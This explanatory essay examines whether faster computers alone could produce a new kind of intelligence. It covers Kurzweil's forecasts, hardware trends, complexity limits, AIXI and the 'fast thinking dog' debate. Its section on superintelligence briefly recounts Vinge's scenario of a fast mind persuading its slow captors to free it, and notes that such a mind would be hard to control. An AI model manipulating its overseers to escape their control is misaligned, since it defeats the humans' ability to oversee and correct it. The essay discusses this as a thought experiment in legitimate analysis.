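# Can faster computers alone produce a new kind of intelligence? Kurzweil's comparison of brains and computers, and its critics

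## Kurzweil's argument from computing power to machine intelligence

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and futurist who has argued since the 1990s that exponential growth in computing power will bring machines to human-level intelligence and then far beyond it. He supports this forecast by treating the brain as a device that performs a certain number of calculations per second, which engineers can match and then exceed. Many people draw a stronger conclusion from this than he does, called the speed-alone claim here, that faster hardware with no better program, data or design would produce a qualitatively new intelligence. Such an intelligence would have an ability that the slower machine would lack even with unlimited time.

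Forecasters care about the difference because computing power has a long and fairly regular price record. Those who think intelligence follows from computing can extend that record to predict when machines will reach human level, while those who think it also takes new methods have to forecast discoveries, which is much harder. The subject is also no longer fringe. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, collects statements from Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Jack Clark that the "singularity" has already begun. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised that word in 1993, used it to mean the runaway progress that would follow once something smarter than humans existed. Kurzweil adopted the word and added a merger between people and their machines.

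### Computers, neurons and Moore's law

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that turns an input into an output, like long multiplication. A program is a set of algorithms in a form that a machine can follow. Operations per second (Kurzweil writes "calculations per second") is the number of elementary steps the machine performs each second.

The brain's signalling cells, called neurons, each maintain a voltage across their outer membrane. Signals from other cells raise or lower this voltage. When it passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels along a fibre to other cells. At the junction with each cell, called a synapse, the spike usually releases chemicals that change the receiving neuron's voltage. The strength of this effect varies between synapses, and learning changes it.

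Moore's law is a trend observed in the chip industry, not a law of physics. Kurzweil tells its history in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008). Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noticed in the mid-1960s that engineers were doubling the density of transistors (a chip's electronic switches) every 12 months. In the mid-1970s he revised the figure to about 24 months.

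### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil sees Moore's law as part of a much longer trend. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) proposed that every evolutionary process, biological or technological, speeds up because each stage supplies the tools for the next. For example, engineers use current computers to design the next generation. People also spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which speeds up progress further.

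Kurzweil's main evidence is a graph of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, which he ranked by how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, after inflation. Steady exponential growth would make a straight line on the graph's scale, but the points curve upwards. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. He calls this "double" exponential growth because the growth rate is also growing.

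The essay also has a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = aW, and that computing adds to knowledge at a rate proportional to power, dW/dt = bV. Putting the two together gives dW/dt = abW, whose solution is ordinary exponential growth, W = W₀ exp(abt). Now suppose spending on computers also grows exponentially, as exp(kt). Then dW/dt = ab exp(kt) W, and the solution is

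W = W₀ exp[(ab/k)(exp(kt) − 1)],

which has an exponential inside the exponential. (The simplified formula printed in the essay has only t² in the exponent, a slower kind of growth, but the equations do support the curve he describes.)

The model's exponential growth depends on the second assumption, that a unit of computing adds to knowledge at the same rate however many of the easy ideas people have already used up. Suppose instead that, with spending held constant, knowledge grew at a rate proportional to the square root of W. The model would then give growth with the square of time rather than exponential growth, so the graph is better evidence than the model.

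Kurzweil also applies the law to technical progress in general, where it is harder to test. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. A century of such doublings comes to about 14,800 years of progress at the starting rate, but he gives a round figure of 20,000 because he thinks the doubling is itself accelerating. Engineers can measure calculations per second per dollar, but "progress" has no agreed unit, and it isn't clear what observation would show that the figure was really 2,000. Kurzweil's argument about machine intelligence needs the law to hold only for computing power.

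### The premises and the dates

That argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The computing power that a dollar buys grows exponentially, and will keep doing so for decades.
2. The brain performs a finite number of operations per second, which Kurzweil put at 2 × 10¹⁶ in 2001 and at 10¹⁶ in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book.
3. A machine with that capacity and the right software can match the human mind.
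4. Electronic circuits are already millions of times faster than neurons and keep improving, so machines that equal people will soon pass them.

The first two premises concern when computers will match the capacity of human brains. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicts that $1,000 will buy the computing capacity of one human brain around 2023 and of the whole human race around 2049. The other two premises concern how that capacity will lead to intelligence. Kurzweil's best-known predictions, human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, depend on all four.

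Kurzweil has barely changed his predicted dates. In a March 2025 talk in Barcelona, transcribed in LifeArchitect's *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), he repeated his date of 2029 for artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI that matches or exceeds people at everything they can do. He also kept 2045 for the singularity but called it "a conservative estimate". That October, according to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, he told an audience at his old university that by 2045 people will have merged with AI and their intelligence will expand "a millionfold". TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him as saying "I still predict 2029" and as doubting Musk's date of 2026 because people would not yet be convinced. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), from November 2026, he gives no dates but predicts that machine thinking, as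 an extension of human thinking, "will expand exponentially".

Some of Kurzweil's admirers wonder why he expects the singularity only in 2045 if machines will match humans in 2029. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked him about this in an October 2024 interview that LifeArchitect also transcribed. Kurzweil answered that the singularity means people expanding their own intelligence, which requires connecting brains to computers. He rejected the idea of a sudden takeoff in favour of continued exponential growth. Kahn reports that Clark, in 2026, uses the word in Vinge's sense, to mean AI speeding up science beyond what humans can easily follow. That could be happening already without confirming or refuting what Kurzweil expects in 2045.

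Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI once seemed eccentric but now seems almost cautious. He recalls a conference at Stanford in 2000, organised in response to his prediction, where about 80 percent of several hundred experts agreed that human-level AI would come but thought it would take a century.

### How much Kurzweil credits to speed

Kurzweil argues that machine intelligence requires more than faster computers. In his 2001 essay, he calls brain-scale hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability, then discusses the machine's organisation and content, which he groups together as "the software of intelligence". In Scientific American he repeats the phrase and ranks software as more important than hardware. He expects to get much of this software by reverse-engineering the brain.

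Kurzweil's timetable also implies that speed alone is not enough. In the magazine version, a $1,000 computer matches the brain's processing power by around 2020, but the software is "largely mastered" only by 2029, when the average personal computer equals a thousand brains. If speed were enough, machine intelligence would arrive with the hardware, about nine years earlier. The 2001 essay describes future scientists as a thousand times more intelligent and, separately, a thousand times faster, which suggests that he distinguishes intelligence from speed.

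In places, though, Kurzweil comes close to claiming that speed alone can produce a new kind of intelligence. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* argues that evolution has an IQ only slightly above zero because it took billions of years to design the eye and the brain. Kurzweil defines intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time, in pursuing a goal. On that definition, running evolution a billion times faster would raise its IQ without changing how it works. It would still proceed by random variation and selection, and it would reach the same eyes and brains sooner. That counts as more intelligence under Kurzweil's definition, but it is not a new ability in the sense that the speed-alone claim requires. A reader who confuses the two will think he has shown more than he has.

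Kurzweil (2005) also uses chess as an example, recalling in *The Singularity Is Near* that Garry Kasparov, the world champion, scorned computer chess in 1992 and lost to a computer five years later. In that passage, he attributes the loss to "the relentless doubling of computer power every year" and does not mention the programmers.

Kurzweil also bases his date on hardware. In the 2025 talk, he says he used the price record of computing to predict human-level intelligence by 2029. But in the same talk he describes the total gain as hardware multiplied by software, and the hardware curve doesn't determine when the software will be ready. The 2029 date may well turn out about right. If it does, that will be partly because software kept pace, which his chart gave no independent reason to expect.

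### Whether the curve flattens

The most common objection to the first premise is that exponential growth does not last. Rabbits released in Australia multiply exponentially until they run short of food and space. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis pressed this point against Kurzweil in *The Singularity Myth* (2006), arguing that natural growth follows an S-curve: slow, then steep, then level. The standard formula is

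x(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀))),

where K is the ceiling and t₀ the midpoint. Well before t₀ this is almost exactly K exp(r(t − t₀)), a pure exponential. So data from the early part of the curve can fit both pictures equally well, and they say very little about where the ceiling is.

Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, and he expected Moore's law itself to end by 2019, when transistor features would be a few atoms wide. But he argues that another technology takes over as the old one levels off, so the successive S-curves add up to continued exponential growth. By his count, computing had gone through five technologies by 2001: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth. He grants that matter and energy set some final limit on computation but does not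 expect computers to reach it this century.

Four successful handovers from one computing technology to the next are decent evidence that a fifth is possible, but not that it must happen. A chain of S-curves can itself level off if each new technology adds less than the last. Still, Kurzweil's forecast has held up fairly well. In the 2025 talk he said that calculations per dollar had grown 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939, a doubling about every 18 months. The formula he fitted to his twentieth-century machines in 2001 gives roughly 10¹⁸ for the same period. The forecast was therefore about fourteen times too high, a fairly small error for a quantity that grew by nearly seventeen powers of ten. This check is crude because it depends on two machines that Kurzweil picked himself, but the result doesn't look like an early flattening.

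Another objection concerns how Kurzweil chose his data points. It is strongest against the general law, for which he plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer and finds that the gaps between them keep shrinking. Critics such as the biologist P. Z. Myers replied that the choice of milestones is arbitrary. Recent events look dense partly because we remember more of them, and a historian who merged the telephone, the radio and the computer into one "electrical age" would get a different curve. Kurzweil responded by pooling fifteen lists, most of them by other people. This answers the suspicion that he chose events to suit himself, but the other compilers also lived in the recent past and may share the same bias. The computing graph is less open to this objection because prices and speeds are on record, although someone still had to decide which 49 machines to include.

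The argument requires exponential growth in computing power only until machines have roughly the brain's capacity, and a government or a large company can build such a machine years before a $1,000 computer matches it. If growth flattened after that, it would weaken the prediction of a millionfold expansion in 2045 much more than the prediction of human-level AI in 2029.

Even if the price of computing keeps falling as Kurzweil expects, that alone does not determine what the extra computing would achieve. It may only make a fixed program finish sooner, although it may give a learning system abilities it would otherwise have lacked. The idea that the brain performs a finite number of operations per second assumes that someone can define one operation of a neuron, and that counting these operations captures what matters about a system whose parts respond non-linearly and keep one another stable.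 Someone or something must also produce "the right software", and whether better hardware helps with this is an open question. Fast electronics might run a mind a million times faster than ours, but that mind might have only thoughts that we could have had given enough time, unless it used the time to design a better mind.

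## What faster hardware changes and what it leaves the same

People use "speed" for at least four properties of computer hardware, which have improved at very different rates. Serial speed is how fast a machine performs steps that must follow one another, while parallel capacity is how many steps it can perform at the same time. Memory has a size and a bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between it and the processor. Cost per operation is the price of a calculation, however the machine performs it. Kurzweil's graph of computing power per $1,000 tracks cost, but his point that circuits are millions of times faster than neurons is about serial speed.

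### Clock rates and "raw speed"

A processor works in time with a clock, an electrical signal that ticks at a steady rate. Desktop clock rates rose 63-fold between 1993 and 2005, from 60 million to 3.8 billion ticks per second (3.8 gigahertz, or GHz), according to Tom's Hardware's *The Mother of All CPU Charts 2005/2006*. They rose much more slowly over the next 19 years. The fastest desktop processor on sale in March 2024, announced that month, had a top rate of 6.2 GHz, about 60 percent higher than in 2005 (Intel, 2024). According to a leak reported in *7 new Intel Nova Lake-S Core Ultra 4000-series CPUs detailed* (Haslam, 2026), Intel's next desktop chips reach at most 5.5 GHz.

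The main obstacle was that faster clocks need more power. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains that by the mid-2000s chips already used so much power that further increases made little economic sense. Intel had suggested in 2000 that 10 GHz might be about five years away. PC Gamer's *Overclockers squeeze a record-topping 9.2 GHz out of a 14900KF* describes how hobbyists eventually came close by using a single core and cooling it with liquid nitrogen.

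Kurzweil's 2005 book charts clock rates up to 2016. The chart's source note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, shows that he took the values from 2001 onwards from a chip-industry roadmap. The roadmap's 2001 edition, in a table that Kahng (2002) reproduces, projected 11.5 GHz for 2010 and 28.8 GHz for 2016.

Designers can increase serial speed by getting more work out of each clock tick, as well as by raising the clock rate. But growth in serial speed slowed too. The National Research Council found that performance on standard test programs that run as a single sequence of instructions improved by more than 50 percent a year until about 2004, and more slowly afterwards.

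Chip makers kept fitting more transistors onto each chip, and in *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*, Rupp expected the extra transistors to provide more cores, units that can each run their own instructions. The graphics processors that now do most AI work take this much further. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 Nvidia chips released between 2007 and 2025. Peak operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a format common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Over 18 years, that is roughly a 6,000-fold gain in arithmetic and a 40-fold gain in memory, so a processor may spend much of its time waiting for data.

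A chip can do more operations per second without a faster clock. Since 2017, for example, Nvidia's chips have included units that multiply small grids of numbers. The first version performed 64 multiplications and 64 additions in a single clock tick, while an ordinary core performed one of each. This is possible because none of the 64 multiplications depends on the result of another.

Cost per operation has also kept falling. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. These figures use peak rates from the chips' specifications, which are often higher than real programs achieve.

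When people say that the "raw speed" of AI hardware has increased a thousandfold, they usually mean that it completes a thousand times as many operations per second. A chain of steps in which each step needs the previous result may finish only slightly sooner. Circuits do run such chains far faster than neurons, but they already had most of that advantage by 2005.

Amdahl's law shows how much this can matter. If a fraction p of a program's work can run in parallel and the rest cannot, N processors speed it up by a factor of

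1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

With p = 0.95, a million processors make the program just under 20 times faster, and adding more will never get it to 20.

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with Sudoku in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. In an easy puzzle you can fill in many blanks independently, but in a hard one each blank depends on others. Extra processors therefore speed up a pile of easy puzzles but not a single hard one, even though both may take the same number of operations. Roughly, they call a problem parallel if a network of manageable size can solve it in very few successive rounds. Adding a million numbers is parallel because processors can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish in 20 rounds.

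Liu and colleagues argue that, in the general case, parallel computing offers no shortcut for predicting the motion of many colliding particles or for answering mathematical questions. They therefore want engineers to build faster serial processors as well as more parallel ones. Their argument depends on the widely held but unproved belief that some problems have no parallel shortcut. They also accept that a parallel method may handle most of the cases that come up in practice.

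### The same outputs, only sooner

Suppose a program turns an input x into an output f(x) in T(x) steps. A machine that performs s steps per second finishes in T(x)/s seconds. Raising s shortens the wait but doesn't change f(x). A slower machine therefore gives the same output eventually, provided it has enough memory. A program that runs out of memory may fail however long anyone waits.

Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation describes a service that runs the same Claude model up to 2.5 times faster, at a higher price, with "no change to intelligence or capabilities".

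The rule holds only if "the same inputs" includes everything that affects the calculation. Language models can seem to break it because, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out, they may answer the same question differently even on a setting that always picks the most probable next word. Willison (2025), in *11th September 2025*, quotes the lab's explanation that servers process requests in batches whose size varies with demand. Computers round their results, so grouping the same additions differently can change a total slightly and occasionally change which word is chosen. The batch size is in effect an input that the user can't see.

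A system that interacts with the world raises a harder problem, because its speed can change what it observes. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter imagines a society of people living inside a computer simulation. He argues that if faster hardware speeds up these people and their surroundings equally, the only change they will notice is that the world outside seems to slow down. If it speeds up only the people, they can think longer about each observation but receive less information per hour of thought. They may then make different decisions, and probably better ones, though Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can get out of a fixed amount of information.

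### When finishing sooner matters

In the simplest case, faster hardware produces the same answers as slower hardware, but soon enough to be useful. The National Research Council notes that a computer that takes 24 hours to forecast tomorrow's weather is useless, but one that takes 12 hours is valuable. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) gives the example of Intel's 286, a 1980s processor that was too slow to recognise live speech but could do so if it ran faster. He adds that most intelligence tests are timed, so extra speed would raise a person's score.

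Speed also helps programs that improve their answer the longer they run, which computer scientists call anytime algorithms. For example, a program that plans a delivery route might start with any route, swap two stops, keep the change if the route gets shorter, and repeat. The driver can interrupt it at any time and still have a usable route. In one minute, a machine that is ten times faster gets as far as the slower machine would in ten minutes.

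But this program can get stuck on a route that no single swap improves, even though a much shorter one exists. After that, running it faster doesn't help. Hutter describes a similar pattern across AI, where unlimited computing lets some anytime algorithms find the best answer to well-defined search and planning problems, but they usually level off below it on realistic learning problems. Experiments are needed to find out how much game programs and language models gain from running longer.

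A faster machine can also learn more than a slower one in the same time. If it does, the two no longer run the same program in the relevant sense, because learning has changed the faster machine more.

### The arithmetic of a million-fold speed-up

How much further a faster machine gets depends on how quickly a problem's cost grows with its size. Let f(n) be the number of steps that a problem of size n takes. If a machine can just manage size n in the time available, a machine a million times faster can manage the size n′ for which

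f(n′) = 10⁶ × f(n).

Let n be the largest problem size a computer can handle in a given time, and n′ the largest size a computer a million times faster can handle in the same time. If the number of steps is proportional to n, n′ is a million times n. If it is proportional to n², n′ is a thousand times n. But if the number of steps is 2ⁿ, n′ = n + log₂(10⁶), which is only about n + 20. The table shows how many items a machine that could previously handle 20 can handle after the speedup.

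| Steps needed | Example | Size before | Size after |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | Reading through a list | 20 | 20 million |
| n² | Comparing every pair of items | 20 | 20,000 |
| 2ⁿ | Trying every possible selection of items | 20 | About 40 |
| n! (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) | Trying every possible order | 20 | 24 |

The problems in the last two rows are the best suited to parallel hardware, because processors can divide up the selections or orders and check them separately. Even so, when a problem takes 2ⁿ steps, each doubling of computing power adds only one item, so exponential growth in computing power produces only linear progress. The 75 quadrillion-fold gain that Kurzweil counts since 1939 would add about 56 items.

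A better method, when one exists, can achieve far more than faster hardware. Trying every possible selection from 20 items takes about a million steps. If a programmer found a way to solve the same problem in n² steps for n items, the original machine could handle about 1,000 items in the same time. With the old method, a machine a million times faster could handle about 40.

Some problems can't be solved by a computer of any speed. The best known is the halting problem, which is to write a program that can examine any other program and its input and always correctly report whether that program will eventually stop. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s showed that no such program can exist. If someone had one, they could use it to build a second program that takes any program as input and checks whether that program would stop when given its own text. The second program then runs forever if the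 answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. Given its own text, it would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction no matter how fast the machine runs.

### Do hard problems limit machine intelligence?

The computer scientist Toby Walsh uses these results against the idea of runaway growth in intelligence. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) argues that even exponential improvements in performance can't keep up with problems whose demand for computing resources grows faster still, and that undecidable problems, like the halting problem, will remain undecidable. Complexity will therefore limit what machines can do on many problems. When he wrote the paper, Walsh still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years.

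Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence doesn't need to solve undecidable problems, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. This seems right, since human scientists can't decide the halting problem either, yet they are much better at science than other animals. A machine could surpass humans by a wide margin while facing the same mathematical limits.

Yampolskiy also suggests, less convincingly, that quantum computers or some undiscovered kind of machine could avoid most of the limits from complexity. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though often extremely slowly, so a quantum computer can't decide any problem that an ordinary one can't. Quantum computers have large known advantages on particular problems, but no one has shown that they make exponentially hard problems easy in general.

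Walsh's most important concession is that much of complexity theory is about the worst case. A problem is hard in this sense if every method takes very long on at least some inputs. Those inputs may be rare, and an approximate answer may be good enough. Delivery companies plan routes every day without proving that they have found the shortest ones. Walsh adds that there are fundamental limits to how good such shortcuts can be, and that even a superhuman intelligence will solve some classes of problem badly. That is probably true, but those classes may not include the problems that matter for designing better machines. His argument is much stronger against the claim that speed alone is enough. On a problem where the running time actually grows as 2ⁿ, progress has to come mainly from better methods or from accepting a less exact answer.

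### AIXI and unlimited computing

Hutter's work also supplies an extreme case on the other side, in which computing makes up for a complete lack of knowledge. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols, the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. V is the reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from zero to one, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Simple environments therefore count for more, and each extra bit halves the weight.

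AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. At each step, it does the following:

1. It finds every program that could have produced everything it has observed so far, given its own past actions.
2. It weights each program by its length, so that a program ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.
3. It works out how much reward each possible plan would bring if each program were true, and averages the results using the weights.
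4. It takes the first action of the best plan, then starts again with the next observation.

The formula for AIXI fits on one line and contains no knowledge of language, physics or chess. Hutter says that with infinite computing power, it would make optimal decisions in any situation. But no real machine can run AIXI exactly, however fast it is, because the first step requires knowing whether programs that are still running will ever produce the right output, which involves the halting problem.

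A machine can approximate AIXI by testing only programs up to a certain length and stopping each one after a certain time. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of candidates, so a machine a million times faster could test programs only about 20 bits longer, roughly two and a half characters of ordinary text.

Hutter argues that if two programs always give the same answers, the faster one isn't necessarily more intelligent. But the example of AIXI leads him to conclude that it is "non-trivial to draw a clear boundary" between speed and intelligence. Suppose two machines run the same approximation of AIXI and have one minute for each decision. The slow machine tests only the most trivial programs and acts almost at random, while the other is unimaginably fast and acts almost perfectly. Anyone watching would call the fast machine far more intelligent, although only their hardware differs.

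This is consistent with the same-outputs rule, because a time limit in minutes makes the machine's speed one of the inputs. If the limit were a fixed number of steps, both machines would make identical decisions. So a deadline makes it harder to separate speed from intelligence, which are otherwise clearly distinct. We also mix the two in everyday judgements of intelligence, since we are usually more impressed by someone who sees the point in a minute than by someone who needs a year.

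This doesn't support the speed-alone claim, because the slow machine would eventually reach the same result if the world stayed unchanged while it computed. The example also requires far more computing than any physical machine could provide. Practical AI systems need vastly less because their designers or training data have already ruled out most of the possibilities AIXI would have to try.

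## What counts as a qualitative leap, and the fast-thinking dog

If two machines run the same program and each has one minute per decision, the faster one can look far more intelligent. To judge whether it is a different kind of intelligence or only a quicker one, we need to know what would count as a different kind.

### Faster minds and better minds

In his 2014 book on superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three ways a mind could greatly exceed ours. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across very general tasks. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

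Speed and collective superintelligence correspond roughly to serial speed and parallel capacity. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary written for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. Someone who thinks and acts ten times faster finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately may find it only a little sooner than one. Quality superintelligence is harder to define, and Bostrom explains it by analogy with the difference between humans and other animals, or between people with and without a particular mental ability.

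Two decades earlier, Vinge (1993) made a similar distinction in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. He imagines a prisoner locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over years of his own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that led the captors to free him. Vinge calls this fast thinking "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would take more than speeding up a human-level mind, though he admits he can't describe it exactly.

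In a 1997 email, Anders Sandberg, later known for his research on brain emulation, distinguished two kinds of intelligence. He called how good a mind's solutions are its qualitative intelligence, and how many problems it gets through in a given time its quantitative intelligence. Speeding up a mind, he wrote, increases only the quantitative kind.

A mind could also be better without being faster. *Building Safer AGI* points out that an AI with restricted hardware might think at human speed and still be qualitatively superintelligent.

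### The unlimited-time test

These distinctions suggest a test. The difference between two systems is a qualitative leap if the slower one couldn't do what the faster one does, even with unlimited time. Otherwise, the faster system is only quicker. With enough memory, Yampolskiy's Intel 286 could have worked through a recording of speech overnight, so a chip that keeps up with the speaker is more useful but not a qualitative leap.

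Other cases are less clear. Most people can't multiply two 100-digit numbers in their heads, however long they try, but they can do it on paper. It seems fair to allow paper, since it stores intermediate results but contributes no method. Teaching is different because it adds information. A six-year-old who can't do calculus may be able to do it fifteen years later, but by then the child has had teachers as well as more time. The claim is about speed alone, without better programs or better data, so the test should count only what the slower system could work out from the information that both systems have.

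A slow system might also build a better one. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom thinks that each kind of superintelligence could eventually create the others, which gives them all the same "indirect reach". But someone who spent a million years designing a better mind would not become that mind. If we credited designers with everything their inventions can do, almost nothing would count as a leap.

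Blind search is the most awkward case for the test. A simple program can write out every string of symbols, shortest first, and check whether each is a valid proof of a given theorem. If a proof exists, the program will eventually find it, so by the test no mathematician can prove anything that this program can't. But an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 characters, and using a machine a million times faster lowers that exponent by only six. Allowing the slower system unlimited time is therefore too generous. A more useful version of the test would give it extra time in proportion to the difference in speed, so it would get a million times longer than a machine a million times faster.

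On that version, the speed-alone claim is false almost by definition, because a slower mind with the same inputs and enough memory eventually reaches the same results. People disagree instead about how much a mind would achieve with the extra time.

### The dog argument

Vinge asked this about a dog whose mind had been greatly accelerated: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He added that if someone "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind before speeding it up, we might see something different. Spelled out, the argument is:

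1. Running a mind faster gives it more thoughts per day, but no thoughts that it couldn't have had at normal speed.
2. A dog couldn't play chess or reach a human insight however long it lived.
3. A faster dog therefore couldn't do so either.
4. Some possible minds are as far beyond ours as ours are beyond a dog's.
5. A faster human therefore couldn't do everything that those minds could do.

Vinge needs the whole argument to show that strong superhumanity would differ from a fast human mind. Walsh, who named it the "fast thinking dog" argument, needs only the part about dogs, which he uses against people who expect machines to become intelligent because chips keep getting faster.

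Versions of the argument differ in confidence, but none adds evidence about dogs. Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, wrote that no amount of speeding up would turn a dog's brain into the equivalent of a human one, but warned that the line between weak and strong superintelligence might not be clear-cut. Walsh wrote only that a faster dog is "unlikely to play chess". Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), summarising Walsh's argument in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, wrote that the dog would "never beat a decent human" at chess.

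Walsh also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who said in 2008 that processing power is "not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Pinker's examples were predictions that never came true, such as domed cities and commuting by jet-pack. They are a reason to distrust forecasts, but they aren't evidence about what faster thinking can do. Walsh gives a better reason of his own, which is that human intelligence depends on many years of experience and training, and it isn't clear that a faster clock can replace them. He accepts that faster computers have helped AI by letting it learn more quickly and from more data.

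Yampolskiy objects that the claim about dogs is an untested intuition. He notes that people have taught animals some sign language and basic arithmetic, and that a dog might learn to play decent chess if someone could train it for thousands of years. He also cites a man who was missing most of his brain but had nearly normal mental abilities, as evidence that brain structures are more general than they look. He considers the argument speculation until someone can test it on an accurate digital dog.

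He is right that nobody has done the experiment. But a trainer who works with a dog for thousands of years supplies information as well as time, so success wouldn't show that speed alone was enough. The case of the man shows that a human brain can develop around severe damage, which is very different from a dog's brain developing human abilities.

The argument also works with a thermostat, which is still a thermostat if it checks the temperature a million times more often. One such example refutes the general claim that any system becomes a better kind of mind if it runs fast enough. The argument is much weaker when extended from dogs to people. People can use language, keep notes and invent new methods, and these abilities may have taken them past a threshold beyond which time makes up for most other differences. If so, a faster human could do far more than we would expect from the dog example.

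### Twenty poodles

In *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) asked a mailing list whether a human brain or a dog's would become a superintelligence if it ran fast enough. He offered an argument that both could. It relies on the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape and can run any program written there. A person with enough scrap paper, time and patience can do the same job by looking up each instruction and carrying it out. Bostrom assumed that a Turing machine can compute whatever a superintelligence does. A person who followed the right program fast enough would therefore produce a superintelligence's answers.

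He then described how to do it with twenty poodles. Trainers would spend a few months teaching them to respond to coloured lights by pushing with a paw, which is all a single step of a Turing machine requires. Engineers would copy the dogs' brains into a vast computer, where the virtual dogs would run back and forth along a virtual tape, following simple instructions written on it. Because bored dogs make mistakes, the majority's answer would count, and any dog that disagreed would get a virtual electric shock. The program on the tape could be a general algorithm for intelligence or a simulation of a human genius's brain.

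Most of the people who replied, under the title *Re: Genius dogs*, were unimpressed. Yudkowsky (1997), who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, answered that the program would be superintelligent, whoever or whatever carried out its steps. He thought Bostrom was making the same mistake as the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man who knows no Chinese but produces sensible replies in it by following rules for manipulating its characters. Searle concluded from this "Chinese room" that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Sandberg agreed with Yudkowsky that the intelligence would exist at a higher level than the dogs, just as ours exists at a higher level than our neurons. He thought an uploaded dog would remain a dog even if it lived for millennia.

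In the objection that matters most for speed, the programmer Hal Finney (1997) pointed out that Bostrom had assumed a superintelligent program already existed, when the interesting question was how hard it would be to write one. The poodle example therefore doesn't support the claim about speed alone, because that claim rules out a better program.

A task that a person could do in principle may take far longer than a lifetime. Kurzweil estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second. At one operation per second, a person working by hand would need over 300 million years to simulate one second of a genius's thought. Even working a million times faster, the person would need over 300 years.

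### A human at a million times normal speed

Finney preferred to ask whether a person whose mind ran a million times faster would be superintelligent using only their own reasoning. He doubted it, arguing that an average person would not come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics however long they thought about physics. He suggested testing this by giving an average person unlimited time on hard problems from the tests of Mensa, the high-IQ society, although cheating might be hard to prevent.

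At a million times normal speed, a mind would do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day. Everitt and colleagues cite Bostrom's estimate that a machine this fast could do more than a millennium of mental work in a day, and they add that people would find it very hard to control. In practice, a speed superintelligence might therefore be about as powerful and as dangerous as a quality superintelligence.

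But much thinking depends on the outside world. A physicist thinking a million times faster than normal would wait 2,700 subjective years for a one-day measurement. That would matter less for relativity, which owed a lot to thought experiments, than for quantum mechanics, which grew out of puzzling laboratory results. Boredom and madness are dangers too. Vinge guessed that a weakly superhuman being would "burn out in a few weeks of outside time". At a million times normal speed, two weeks would feel like about 38,000 years.

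The history of science gives some idea of what more thinking achieves. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter estimated that between 1800 and 2000 the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about the same factor. The commenter blamed organisation, because scientists can't read or even notice most of what others produce. Another thought that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. A third, who had worked on the material graphene, said that experiments on it went from simple to extremely difficult within a few years.

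If the problem is keeping up with other people's work, a single very fast human mind would largely avoid it, but if the easy discoveries have run out, that mind would face the same difficulty as everyone else. The numbers are rough estimates from a forum, but they give us reason not to assume that a million times more thought means a million times more insight.

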